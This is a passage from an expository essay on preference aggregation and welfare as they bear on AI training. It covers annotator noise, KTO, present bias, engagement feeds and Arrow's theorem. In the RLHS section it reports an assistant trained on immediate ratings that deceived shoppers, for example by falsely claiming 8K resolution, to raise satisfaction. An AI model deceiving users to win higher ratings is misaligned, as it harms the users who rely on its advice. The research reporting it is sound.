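Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis used PluriHarms, but not the repeated or reworded requests. For each annotator, they divided the variation in scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variation in random sets of that annotator's scores. They then simulated panels of five people, drawn either from all annotators or from the half with the lower ratios.

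A low ratio may not indicate a stable preference. Someone who scores every privacy request at 70 gets a lower ratio than someone who scores the trivial ones at 10 and the serious ones at 90, although the second person may be paying closer attention. The half of raters with lower ratios also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers interpret this as a sign that unstable raters are too permissive, but it could equally mean that people who judge by topic are stricter than people who judge case by case.

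The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which reports 17 changed verdicts for the low-ratio panels, or 11% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. Panels from the high-ratio half changed another 11 verdicts, and the combined 28 out of 150 is close to 18.6%, so the figure may include both. Panels of five will sometimes disagree by chance, and the paper doesn't compare its filtering with dropping half of the annotators at random. Filtering can probably change some verdicts, partly because it removes people's votes along with their noise, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

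### Would a better noise model be enough?

Inattention alone could explain much of this inconsistency. A bored annotator might give a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next because she wants to finish. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but they present no analysis to support this. The scores are equally bad for training a reward model under either explanation, because they carry no information about the reply. The remedies differ, because better pay or more time might help a bored annotator but can't help one who has no opinion about "Hi there!"

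Defenders of standard practice can also propose better statistics, such as a model that estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to the careless ones, but this would mainly help where the errors are random. Among the three pairs of equivalent requests, both versions of a harmless question about executives' education had an average score of 6.2. The two versions of a question about security research averaged 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22% of annotators had changed their scores by more than 30 points, so the individual changes largely cancelled out, as random errors would. The two versions of the reactor request, however, averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and more ratings would not close that gap.

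One reworded request is little evidence for a general claim, and a single researcher decided that the two versions were equivalent. The researchers' follow-up survey had 15 participants and found a significant wording effect in one of two pairs. Still, a statistical model can correct for wording only if the data include answers to more than one wording, and most preference datasets don't include such answers.

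Nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting annotators in this way produces a better model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. They also show that checking would be cheap. Repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 ratings, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a $5,000 bill, which seems worth paying. The evidence so far shows that some ratings are not preferences, but there is no reliable estimate of how many.

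### A training loss borrowed from prospect theory

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also brings behavioural economics into AI training, by building a version of prospect theory's value function into the training loss (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It learns from single answers marked as good or bad, which are cheaper to collect than comparisons between pairs of answers.

The method starts from r, the logarithm of an answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. If training has made the answer more likely, r is positive. The reference point z₀ is the model's average drift from the starting model. The value of an answer and the loss are then:

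value of a good answer = w × σ(k(r − z₀))

value of a bad answer = w × σ(k(z₀ − r))

loss = w − value

Here σ(t) is 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The weight w can differ between good and bad answers, and k sets how quickly the curve flattens. With w = 1 and k = 0.1, which are common settings, a good answer at the reference point has a loss of 0.5. When r is 10 above the reference point, the loss falls to 0.27, and at 50 above it is below 0.01, so training can reduce it very little further. A bad answer with r 10 above the reference point has a loss of 0.73.

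KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and diminishing sensitivity. By default it has no loss aversion, since good and bad answers get equal weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best when the good answers, as a group, get between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, although they suggest the reverse for tasks such as preventing toxic output. When they doubled the relative weight on bad answers, bringing it close to the median human loss aversion of 2.25, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. The score on school mathematics problems fell by 6.5 points, and two other test scores changed by less than two points.

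KTO did well as a training method. In one comparison on school mathematics problems, replacing direct preference optimisation with KTO raised the score from 40% to 53.5%. Replacing KTO's curved value function with a straight line cut the score on the reasoning tasks to 6.1%. But these results have a good explanation that doesn't involve human psychology. Where the curve is flat, an answer has little influence on training, so the method largely ignores extreme cases, many of which may be mislabelled. The curve also applies to changes in a model's probabilities, which annotators never see. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

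Later work has mostly adopted KTO for practical reasons. *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual, giving as a reason that KTO tolerates unequal numbers of good and bad examples. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts the idea to safety in continuous control problems, such as steering a robot.

A follow-up to KTO restores a part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out, which is that people tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They may treat a 20% chance of the top prize as if it were 30%, for example. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, argue that this helps to explain why models usually learn more from fresh samples of their own answers than from a fixed collection of other models' answers. They regularly updated the reference model, the copy used to measure how far training has moved the model,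 and limited how much a change in the probability of any one token (a word or part of a word) could count. Without these changes, models trained on fresh answers had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as models trained on fixed data. With both changes, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on fixed data did as well as one trained on fresh answers.

This is stronger evidence for the training method than for the psychological theory behind it. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, a step only loosely connected with how people perceive odds. A reward model supplied the labels, and another AI model, GPT-4.1, judged the results. The changes also helped in mathematics, where human perception doesn't affect whether a solution is correct. There, they let the researchers collect fresh answers 64 times less often with no loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that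 prospect theory may not apply to generated text.

Even if somebody found the right curve for text, that wouldn't necessarily mean an AI system should aim for whatever scores highest on it. One argument for doing so is that loss aversion may be part of what a person cares about. If Ana would suffer more from losing $100 than she would enjoy winning it, a financial assistant that treats the two as equal serves her badly.

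In the disease problem, the programme that saves 200 people is worth 106 on Tversky and Kahneman's curve when the description mentions lives saved and −439 when it mentions deaths. Preventing every death would raise the second figure only to zero. A system rewarded on this scale could therefore gain more by rewording its report than by saving everyone. KTO doesn't create this incentive, because it calculates its reference point from how far the model has drifted.

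A safer approach would be to use the theory to correct people's answers for known distortions before deciding what to aim at. Someone then has to decide which parts of the curve are mistakes. A person who sees both versions of the disease problem has a reason to change one of her answers, but she may still refuse the coin toss however well she understands it.

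## Which choices count toward a person's welfare

Someone who understands a bet on a coin toss and still refuses it may simply dislike losing. Other choices are harder to interpret because the same person also makes the opposite choice. Most afternoons, Ana decides to put her phone down at 11 that night and go to sleep, but at 11 she keeps scrolling through short videos until 1. The next morning she is tired and wishes she had gone to bed. An app that learns from her behaviour at night will offer more videos, while one that learns from her afternoon plan will remind her to stop. Someone has to decide which of her conflicting choices show what is good for her.

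### What she chose and how it felt

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. At 11 pm, Ana chooses scrolling over sleep, so scrolling has the higher decision utility. To find her experienced utility, Kahneman would add up how she feels from moment to moment. Suppose scrolling makes each of two hours 3 points better than it would otherwise have been, and tiredness makes each of ten hours the next day 1 point worse. She gains 6 points and loses 10, so on this measure she would have been better off going to bed.

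If tiredness lowered each hour's score by only half a point, she would gain more than she lost, and her regret would be a mistake. Her regret can't replace the hourly scores, because Kahneman also found that people remember an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

The economist Douglas Bernheim argues that measures of well-being face serious conceptual difficulties. One problem is that people may care about things other than their feelings, such as news of a friend in hospital. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts that brain scans can help to identify moments when craving overrides a plan, but points out that "no measurement of any kind selects the welfare criterion itself". Zhu argues that, for the same reason, the internal reward signals of AI systems trained on human feedback are not measures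 of welfare.

### A rule for conflicting choices

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) keeps choice as the guide to welfare. Under its rule, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. This must hold in every circumstance that might affect her choice without changing the options, such as the wording, the default or when she chooses. If her choices are consistent, the rule gives the same ranking as revealed preference.

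Suppose Ana can stop at 11 p.m., 1 a.m. or 4 a.m. In the afternoon she chooses 11, at night she chooses 1, and she never chooses 4 when either of the others is available. Stopping at 11 or 1 is therefore better for her than stopping at 4, but the rule can't rank 11 against 1 because she sometimes chooses each over the other. The more a person's choices depend on circumstances, the more such gaps her ranking will have.

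The rule leaves some pairs of options unranked, but it never overrides a choice that counts as evidence. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property can rank a pair that theirs leaves unranked. They also prove that the ranking is never circular, provided the evidence includes choices from every finite set of options.

Some gaps can be closed by excluding choices made by people who misperceive their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, but this isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use makes a user misjudge rewards when she encounters cues associated with the drug. They would therefore judge an addict's welfare by the choices she makes away from those cues.

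Whether Ana's choice at 11 is suspect depends on what she knows. If autoplay keeps her from noticing the time, her afternoon plan is the better evidence. If she can see the clock and knows how tired she will be, she hasn't misperceived anything, so her choice still counts. Her choices alone can't settle whether to trust the plan or the later choice. Bernheim and Rangel note that one could trust the plan because she made it at a distance from temptation, or the later choice because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

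### What a better-informed Ana would want

Others count informed preferences, the ones a person would have with full information and sound reasoning. The economist John Harsanyi added that she should be in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it survives repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, also a philosopher, asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want.

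Ana already knows that she will be tired, so more facts may change nothing. On Harsanyi's definition, someone has to decide whether a person holding a phone at midnight is in a suitable state of mind. Under Brandt's test, Ana might picture the next morning over and over, and if her urge to scroll survived, he would have to count it as rational. Railton's definition suits her case best, because a fully informed Ana might find it easy to stop but would know that the real Ana finds it hard, and might want her to leave the phone in the kitchen. All three definitions require a prediction about a hypothetical version of the person, which an app cannot check.

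### Whether there is a rational Ana to find

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly. They argue that this practice treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If we removed the influence of Ana's boredom and the app's design, we might find no settled ranking of sleep and videos. Her afternoon plan has psychological causes too, such as the headache she has had since breakfast.

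Hausman, who wants economists to use a single concept of preference, questioned this criticism. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. A later reply, *The econ within or the econ above*, defends purified preferences without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how she reasons). This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology. But Ana's attitudes would fit together whether she gave up her bedtime or the videos, so coherence alone doesn't favour either.

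Sugden's alternative is to value opportunity, on the view that people do better when they can get more of the things they might want, whether or not their wants are consistent. As Collins explains in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Sugden wants to base economics on contractarianism instead of utilitarianism. A contractarian asks whether each person has reason to agree to an arrangement, rather than adding up everyone's welfare.

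This view counts against an app that locks Ana out at 11 without asking her. Its implications are less clear for a lock that she sets herself at 4 pm, which gives her an extra option in the afternoon and removes one at night. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users authorise from goals that others impose on them, a distinction that would permit the lock she sets herself. For a product designer, that is probably the best answer available. But it still favours what Ana wants in the afternoon over what she wants at night, because she authorises the lock when the videos are hours away. Bernheim and Rangel make the same point about any choice between choices, since a person has to make it at a distance from the reward.

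### Present bias

Economists often explain conflicts like Ana's by present bias, the extra weight that people give to whatever is happening now. At time t, a person with present bias maximises

U(t) = u(c_t) + β × [ δ·u(c_{t+1}) + δ²·u(c_{t+2}) + … ]

Here u(c_t) is the value of what happens at time t. The factor δ discounts each further period, and β, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of all future periods relative to the present.

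Suppose two more hours of videos are worth 6 to Ana at night, and the tiredness they cause is worth −9 to her the next day. Let β be 0.5, and let δ be close enough to 1 to ignore over a single day. At night, scrolling is worth 6 − 0.5 × 9 = 1.5, so she carries on. In the afternoon, both the videos and the tiredness are in the future, so scrolling is worth 0.5 × (6 − 9) = −1.5, and she plans to stop. Before discounting, she values the videos and the tiredness the same at both times.

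Many economists judge welfare by setting β to 1, which makes scrolling a loss of 3 for Ana whenever she considers it. Bernheim and Rangel provide some support for this standard in the case of a consumer who spreads a budget over time. They count only choices that settle a whole plan at once, so the best plan is the one the consumer would choose at the very first moment. If that moment is short, present bias has little effect on the plan. The result doesn't help settle which of Ana's two bedtimes is better for her, because at 11 she can still choose between the same two options she considered in the afternoon.

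### What session length can reveal

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that sincerely wants to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. While it does, an item is worth v on average, and every item costs W, the value of doing something else. With probability p, system 1 carries her on to the next item even if system 2 has had enough. For a user who visits at all, the averages are:

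items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she views after she would rather leave. If v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, Ana wants ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each.

| Chance that impulse carries her on (p) | Videos watched | Unwanted videos | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
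| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Ana foresees that a visit would leave her worse off, so she quits. If a platform raised p step by step, her sessions would lengthen until she suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if p is all the platform can change, engagement is highest at the point where the user gains nothing. Sessions can also lengthen because the videos get better. If p stayed at 0 and better videos raised q to about 0.93, Ana would again watch 14, but her net utility would be 7 instead of 1.

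Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If each video's average value were 1.5 + 0.4p, her utility would rise from 5 to 6 at p = 0.5, then fall to zero near p = 0.9.

When p is 0.8 in the table, Ana regrets the last four videos of an average session, but she is still slightly better off visiting than staying away. Her regret is therefore good evidence about the end of the session but not about the app as a whole. The model supports these conclusions only because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the real ones.

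### Feeds ranked by clicks and by answers

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter promoted with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

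Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable guide to what people say they want in general, but a bad one for political content.

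The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets she most wanted to see out of about 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side; attacks on her opponents were about as common in both feeds.

Nobody used this third feed, and about half of the tweets available for it had been selected based on engagement, so the study can't show how people would fare with such a feed over months. It does show that answers and clicks can lead to different feeds, but not that the answers are better evidence of welfare, since people may tell a researcher what they think they ought to want.

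Different kinds of engagement can also conflict. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). Users' stated values correlated positively with those expressed by the accounts they followed (0.30) but negatively with those the ranking amplified (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and a replication found a slight match for Republicans.

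Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that fitted a user's values. Replies had little relation to that fit, with correlations of −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users who argue with posts they dislike may therefore receive more of them. They have not tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. If they are right, a platform could reduce the mismatch by giving replies less weight, without asking users anything.

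### Why more behaviour would not settle it

Even complete knowledge of Ana's behaviour would leave her goals open. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer explains this behaviour with a reward, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her errors. Any reward fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely. All of these explanations fit Ana:

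| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be rested | Sensibly in the afternoon, impulsively at night |
| To do whatever she is doing at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid whatever she is doing at each moment | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore her wants |

A scientist would normally prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Ana's behaviour. A program that does this needs only a few extra lines to produce any of the last three rows, so those rows are all close to the shortest possible. The first row also has a mirror image, in which she wants to be tired and always plans backwards, and it takes hardly any more code because it only reverses two signs.

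These results assume a programming language in which such steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation in the first row is more complex than those in the last three. It has to specify how strong each of her biases is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias.

Normative assumptions would help. These are assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People already share many of them, which is why most of us would choose the first row at once. Setting β to 1 and treating system 2 as the real user are both normative assumptions.

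Evidence about how a person reaches a decision may also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet in poker with a strong hand. She may want to win and call because her cards are good, or she may want Bob to win and call because his confidence suggests he has an even better hand. An observer could tell these motives apart from the steps in her reasoning, but would have to know which part of her thinking represents the cards and which represents Bob.

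### Asking after the consequences

Another possible assumption is that people judge advice better once they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) base a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, on this assumption. When someone rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation, she has to guess how its advice will work out, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. Their method delays the rating until a language model has simulated what she does next and what happens as a result.

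They tested the method mainly on a shopping assistant that could see the details of three products, but the customer couldn't. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase didn't meet her requirement got −1. Otherwise, her utility was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, if she paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400, her utility was 0.8. A language model played the customer and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

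With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction and utility rose together. The researchers then had 200 people use assistants trained in these two ways:

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
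|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction with the two assistants was almost identical, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. The result is strong for this kind of task. However, the researchers gave each participant a requirement to meet, so what she was supposed to want was never in doubt, and in hindsight she only learned a fact she had been missing.

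When Ana scrolls at 11 p.m., she can see the clock, so her choice doesn't come from a lack of information. A feed trained on the ratings she gives at breakfast would probably not keep her up, because its designers decided to trust her morning judgement over her judgement at night.

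## What social choice theory assumes about preferences

Trusting Ana's morning rating over her choice at night means deciding what counts as her preference. Classical social choice theory starts after that decision. It assumes that each person has one complete and transitive ranking of the options, however they formed it. The problem is how to combine these rankings, which is hard even when nobody is confused, inattentive or at odds with herself.

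### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to decide whether a public chatbot should answer legal questions briefly, answer them in full or refer people to a lawyer.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Full | Referral |
| Ben | Full | Referral | Brief |
| Chloe | Referral | Brief | Full |

Ana and Chloe prefer brief answers to full ones. Ana and Ben prefer full answers to referrals. Ben and Chloe prefer referrals to brief answers. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so no option is a Condorcet winner, which would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

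The group could hold two votes in a row and accept the result, but then the order of voting would decide the winner. If they first vote between brief and full answers, brief answers win and then lose to referral. If they start with full answers against referral, brief answers win the second vote, and if they start with referral against brief answers, full answers win it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that cycles would be probable in large electorates if all combinations of rankings were equally likely. Even small departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. They cannot occur among an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along one shared scale and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite.

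### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule would do better. Instead of testing rules one at a time, he wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
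- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more options. Majority voting meets all of them except social ordering.

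One common proof shows that the first four conditions give one person all the power. A set of people is decisive if the group prefers x to y whenever everyone in the set does, whatever anyone else thinks. Weak Pareto makes the whole group decisive. The main step shows that if two people are decisive together, one of them is decisive alone.

Suppose Ana and Ben are decisive and everyone has the rankings in the table. Both prefer full answers to referrals, so the group does too. If the group also prefers brief answers to referrals, Ana has got her way against both of the others. If it doesn't, it ranks full answers above referrals and referrals at least level with brief answers. By transitivity, it then ranks full answers above brief ones, so Ben has got his way against both of the others. By independence, whichever of them got their way will also prevail on that pair of options whenever the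 other two both take the opposite side, regardless of where anyone ranks the third option.

Control over one pair then extends to every other pair. Suppose the group prefers brief to referral when Ana does, even if the others disagree. Now suppose she ranks brief first, referral second and full third, while the others both put referral first. The group prefers brief to referral because Ana does, and referral to full because everybody does, so it must prefer brief to full. Ben and Chloe could have ranked brief and full in either order, so Ana controls that pair as well. Similar steps give her every pair. In a larger population, the same argument shows that when a decisive group is split in two, one part is decisive on its own. Repeating the split leaves a single dictator.

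### What a ranking leaves out

Arrow's rules use only ordinal information. Chloe may think that full legal answers from a chatbot would be a disaster, while Ana hardly minds which kind of answer it gives, but their rankings don't show this difference. Arrow excluded such information because he believed that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

In Arrow's account, a person's preferences depend on both her tastes, which concern her own consumption, and her values, which concern society. She may rank brief answers first because she likes reading them or because she thinks they serve the public better. Arrow's theorem applies either way, since it uses only the order in which she ranks the options.

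Sen showed that richer information about welfare opens a way out. Suppose we could measure how well each person would fare under each option:

| | Brief | Full | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Chloe | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| Lowest | 4 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers give the same three rankings as before, but the cycle is gone. A utilitarian, who adds up welfare, would choose full answers. Someone who follows the maximin rule, which ranks options by the welfare of the worst-off person, would choose brief ones. Both rules meet Arrow's conditions once we restate the conditions in terms of welfare numbers.

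Both rules also require comparisons between people. Adding makes sense only if a point is worth the same to everybody. Multiplying Ana's numbers by four would leave her own choices unchanged, even among gambles, but brief answers would then beat full ones by 45 to 44. Choices among gambles provide only cardinal utility without such comparisons. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds with that information. Maximin requires less information. It only requires knowing whether Chloe with full answers is worse off than Ben with brief ones.

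Comparing different people's welfare requires a common scale. If we measured welfare by how fully people satisfy their preferences, someone content with cheap food would count as equally well off as someone satisfied only by caviar. The fairness of this is doubtful, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Choosing a scale is partly a moral decision, so more data about people's rankings can't settle it.

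### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi reached the utilitarian formula by another route, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, which he published in 1955. He considered lotteries, in which each outcome x has a known probability p(x). His aggregation theorem gives the social value of a lottery L as

W(L) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₓ p(x)uᵢ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for outcome x, and wᵢ is a positive weight. The inner sum is her expected utility, and the outer sum adds these up across people.

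Greaves lists three assumptions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first two are that each individual's ranking of lotteries and society's ranking both satisfy the requirements of expected-utility theory. The third is unanimity: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society, and if at least one person also strictly prefers it, society strictly prefers it too. The set-up also assumes that people agree on how likely each outcome is, though they may want different things.

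Harsanyi's proof uses unanimity to show that the social value depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries gives each person the average of her two expected utilities, and it must also give society the average of the two social values. Only a weighted sum always preserves averages in this way. The result does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi considered one fixed set of preferences and allowed the weights to change if the preferences did.

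The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so treating people equally still requires a way to compare their welfare. Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that uᵢ describes how a person chooses among gambles, which may not measure her welfare. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one. This answers the charge that he was confused, but others may still prefer a different scale.

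The economist Peter Diamond raised another objection, about fairness. If Ana and Ben would benefit equally from the only dose of a medicine, the formula with equal weights gives the same value to tossing a coin for it as to giving it to Ana, but many people think the coin toss is better.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Unanimity is much less convincing when people hold different beliefs, even though it looks like the safest of these assumptions. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing. If each is 85% sure that he will win, his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both prefer the duel. But they can't both be right about their chances, and their utilities will add up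 to −4 whoever wins.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement in which people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-modernising neighbour. Some want the bridge to end their old way of life and expect that it will. Others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an organisation willing to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

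The same thing can happen in annotation. A dataset would record agreement between two annotators who prefer a reply that quotes a politician at length, even if one prefers it because she supports him and thinks the quotation will win him votes, and the other because she opposes him and thinks it will lose him votes.

Different beliefs also undermine Harsanyi's result. If people differ in both beliefs and utilities, a social ranking that respects every unanimous preference and maximises expected utility is generally dictatorial or impossible. Gilboa and colleagues avoid this by applying unanimity only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Society's utilities and probabilities are then both weighted sums of the individuals'. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) would also count a unanimous preference if some single set of beliefs could justify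 it for everyone. No such beliefs exist for the duel, because each man needs a better than five-in-six chance of winning.

Even people who agree about probabilities can mislead an observer. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds very few white ones, put it back, and tell nobody what they saw. Anyone who draws a white ball will think the other person probably didn't, so the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. If both report that an odd total is more likely, an observer can work out that both drew white, which makes the total two. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar problem for the rule that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed, which can commit society to a preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know. Letting people share their information before anyone aggregates their views would help in both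 cases.

### Preferences about other people's lives

Arrow's framework also allows preferences about matters that seem to be other people's business. Sen's liberal paradox, from 1970, involves two men, Lewd and Prude, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

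Suppose each man has the right to decide what he reads. Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Prude would rather not read it, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", which completes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule covering all possible preferences can avoid cycles, respect unanimity and give even two people one such right each.

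One response is to exclude people's preferences about others' private affairs. Another is to say that Sen described rights badly. On this view, Lewd's right is a freedom to pick up the book, not a power to fix part of society's ranking. The two men might then end up with one outcome when both would prefer another, but nobody would have violated their rights.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a more general distinction between personal preferences, about what one will have or enjoy oneself, and external preferences, about what others should have. Suppose 45 people want a swimming pool and 55 want a theatre, which they would use themselves. Another 20 would use neither but support the pool because they admire athletes, so the pool wins by 65 to 55. Dworkin called this double counting, because the swimmers benefit both from their own preferences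 and from other people's good opinion of them. The outcome is worse when the 20 vote out of contempt for theatregoers, who then lose because others think they deserve less.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody has been counted twice. Each of the 120 people has one vote, and leaving out the 20 would mean not counting them at all. Excluding every external preference would also discard a parent's hopes for her children and a citizen's objection to an injustice that doesn't affect her. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but his reply doesn't resolve Dworkin's worry about contempt. Dworkin thought that personal and external preferences were often too entangled to separate in a vote, and relied on rights to protect the people likely to lose.

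Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion in 1977, ruling out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Without this exclusion, total utility would rise if a man suffered a loss of 500 while 1,000 spectators each gained 1 from watching. Harsanyi argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person gives no reason to help him hurt another. However, someone has to make a moral judgment about which preferences are antisocial, so the calculation no longer rests on preferences alone. For example, a worker who resents her manager's bonus may be envious, or she may be right that it is unfair.

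RLHF makes this problem hard to avoid because annotators judge replies that other people will read. An annotator who marks down a reply about contraception may think it inaccurate or may disapprove of the person asking, and her label doesn't show which.

### Votes as evidence and votes as claims

Condorcet also argued for majority voting on questions with a correct answer. His jury theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that voters make their mistakes independently. If p is 0.6, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse.

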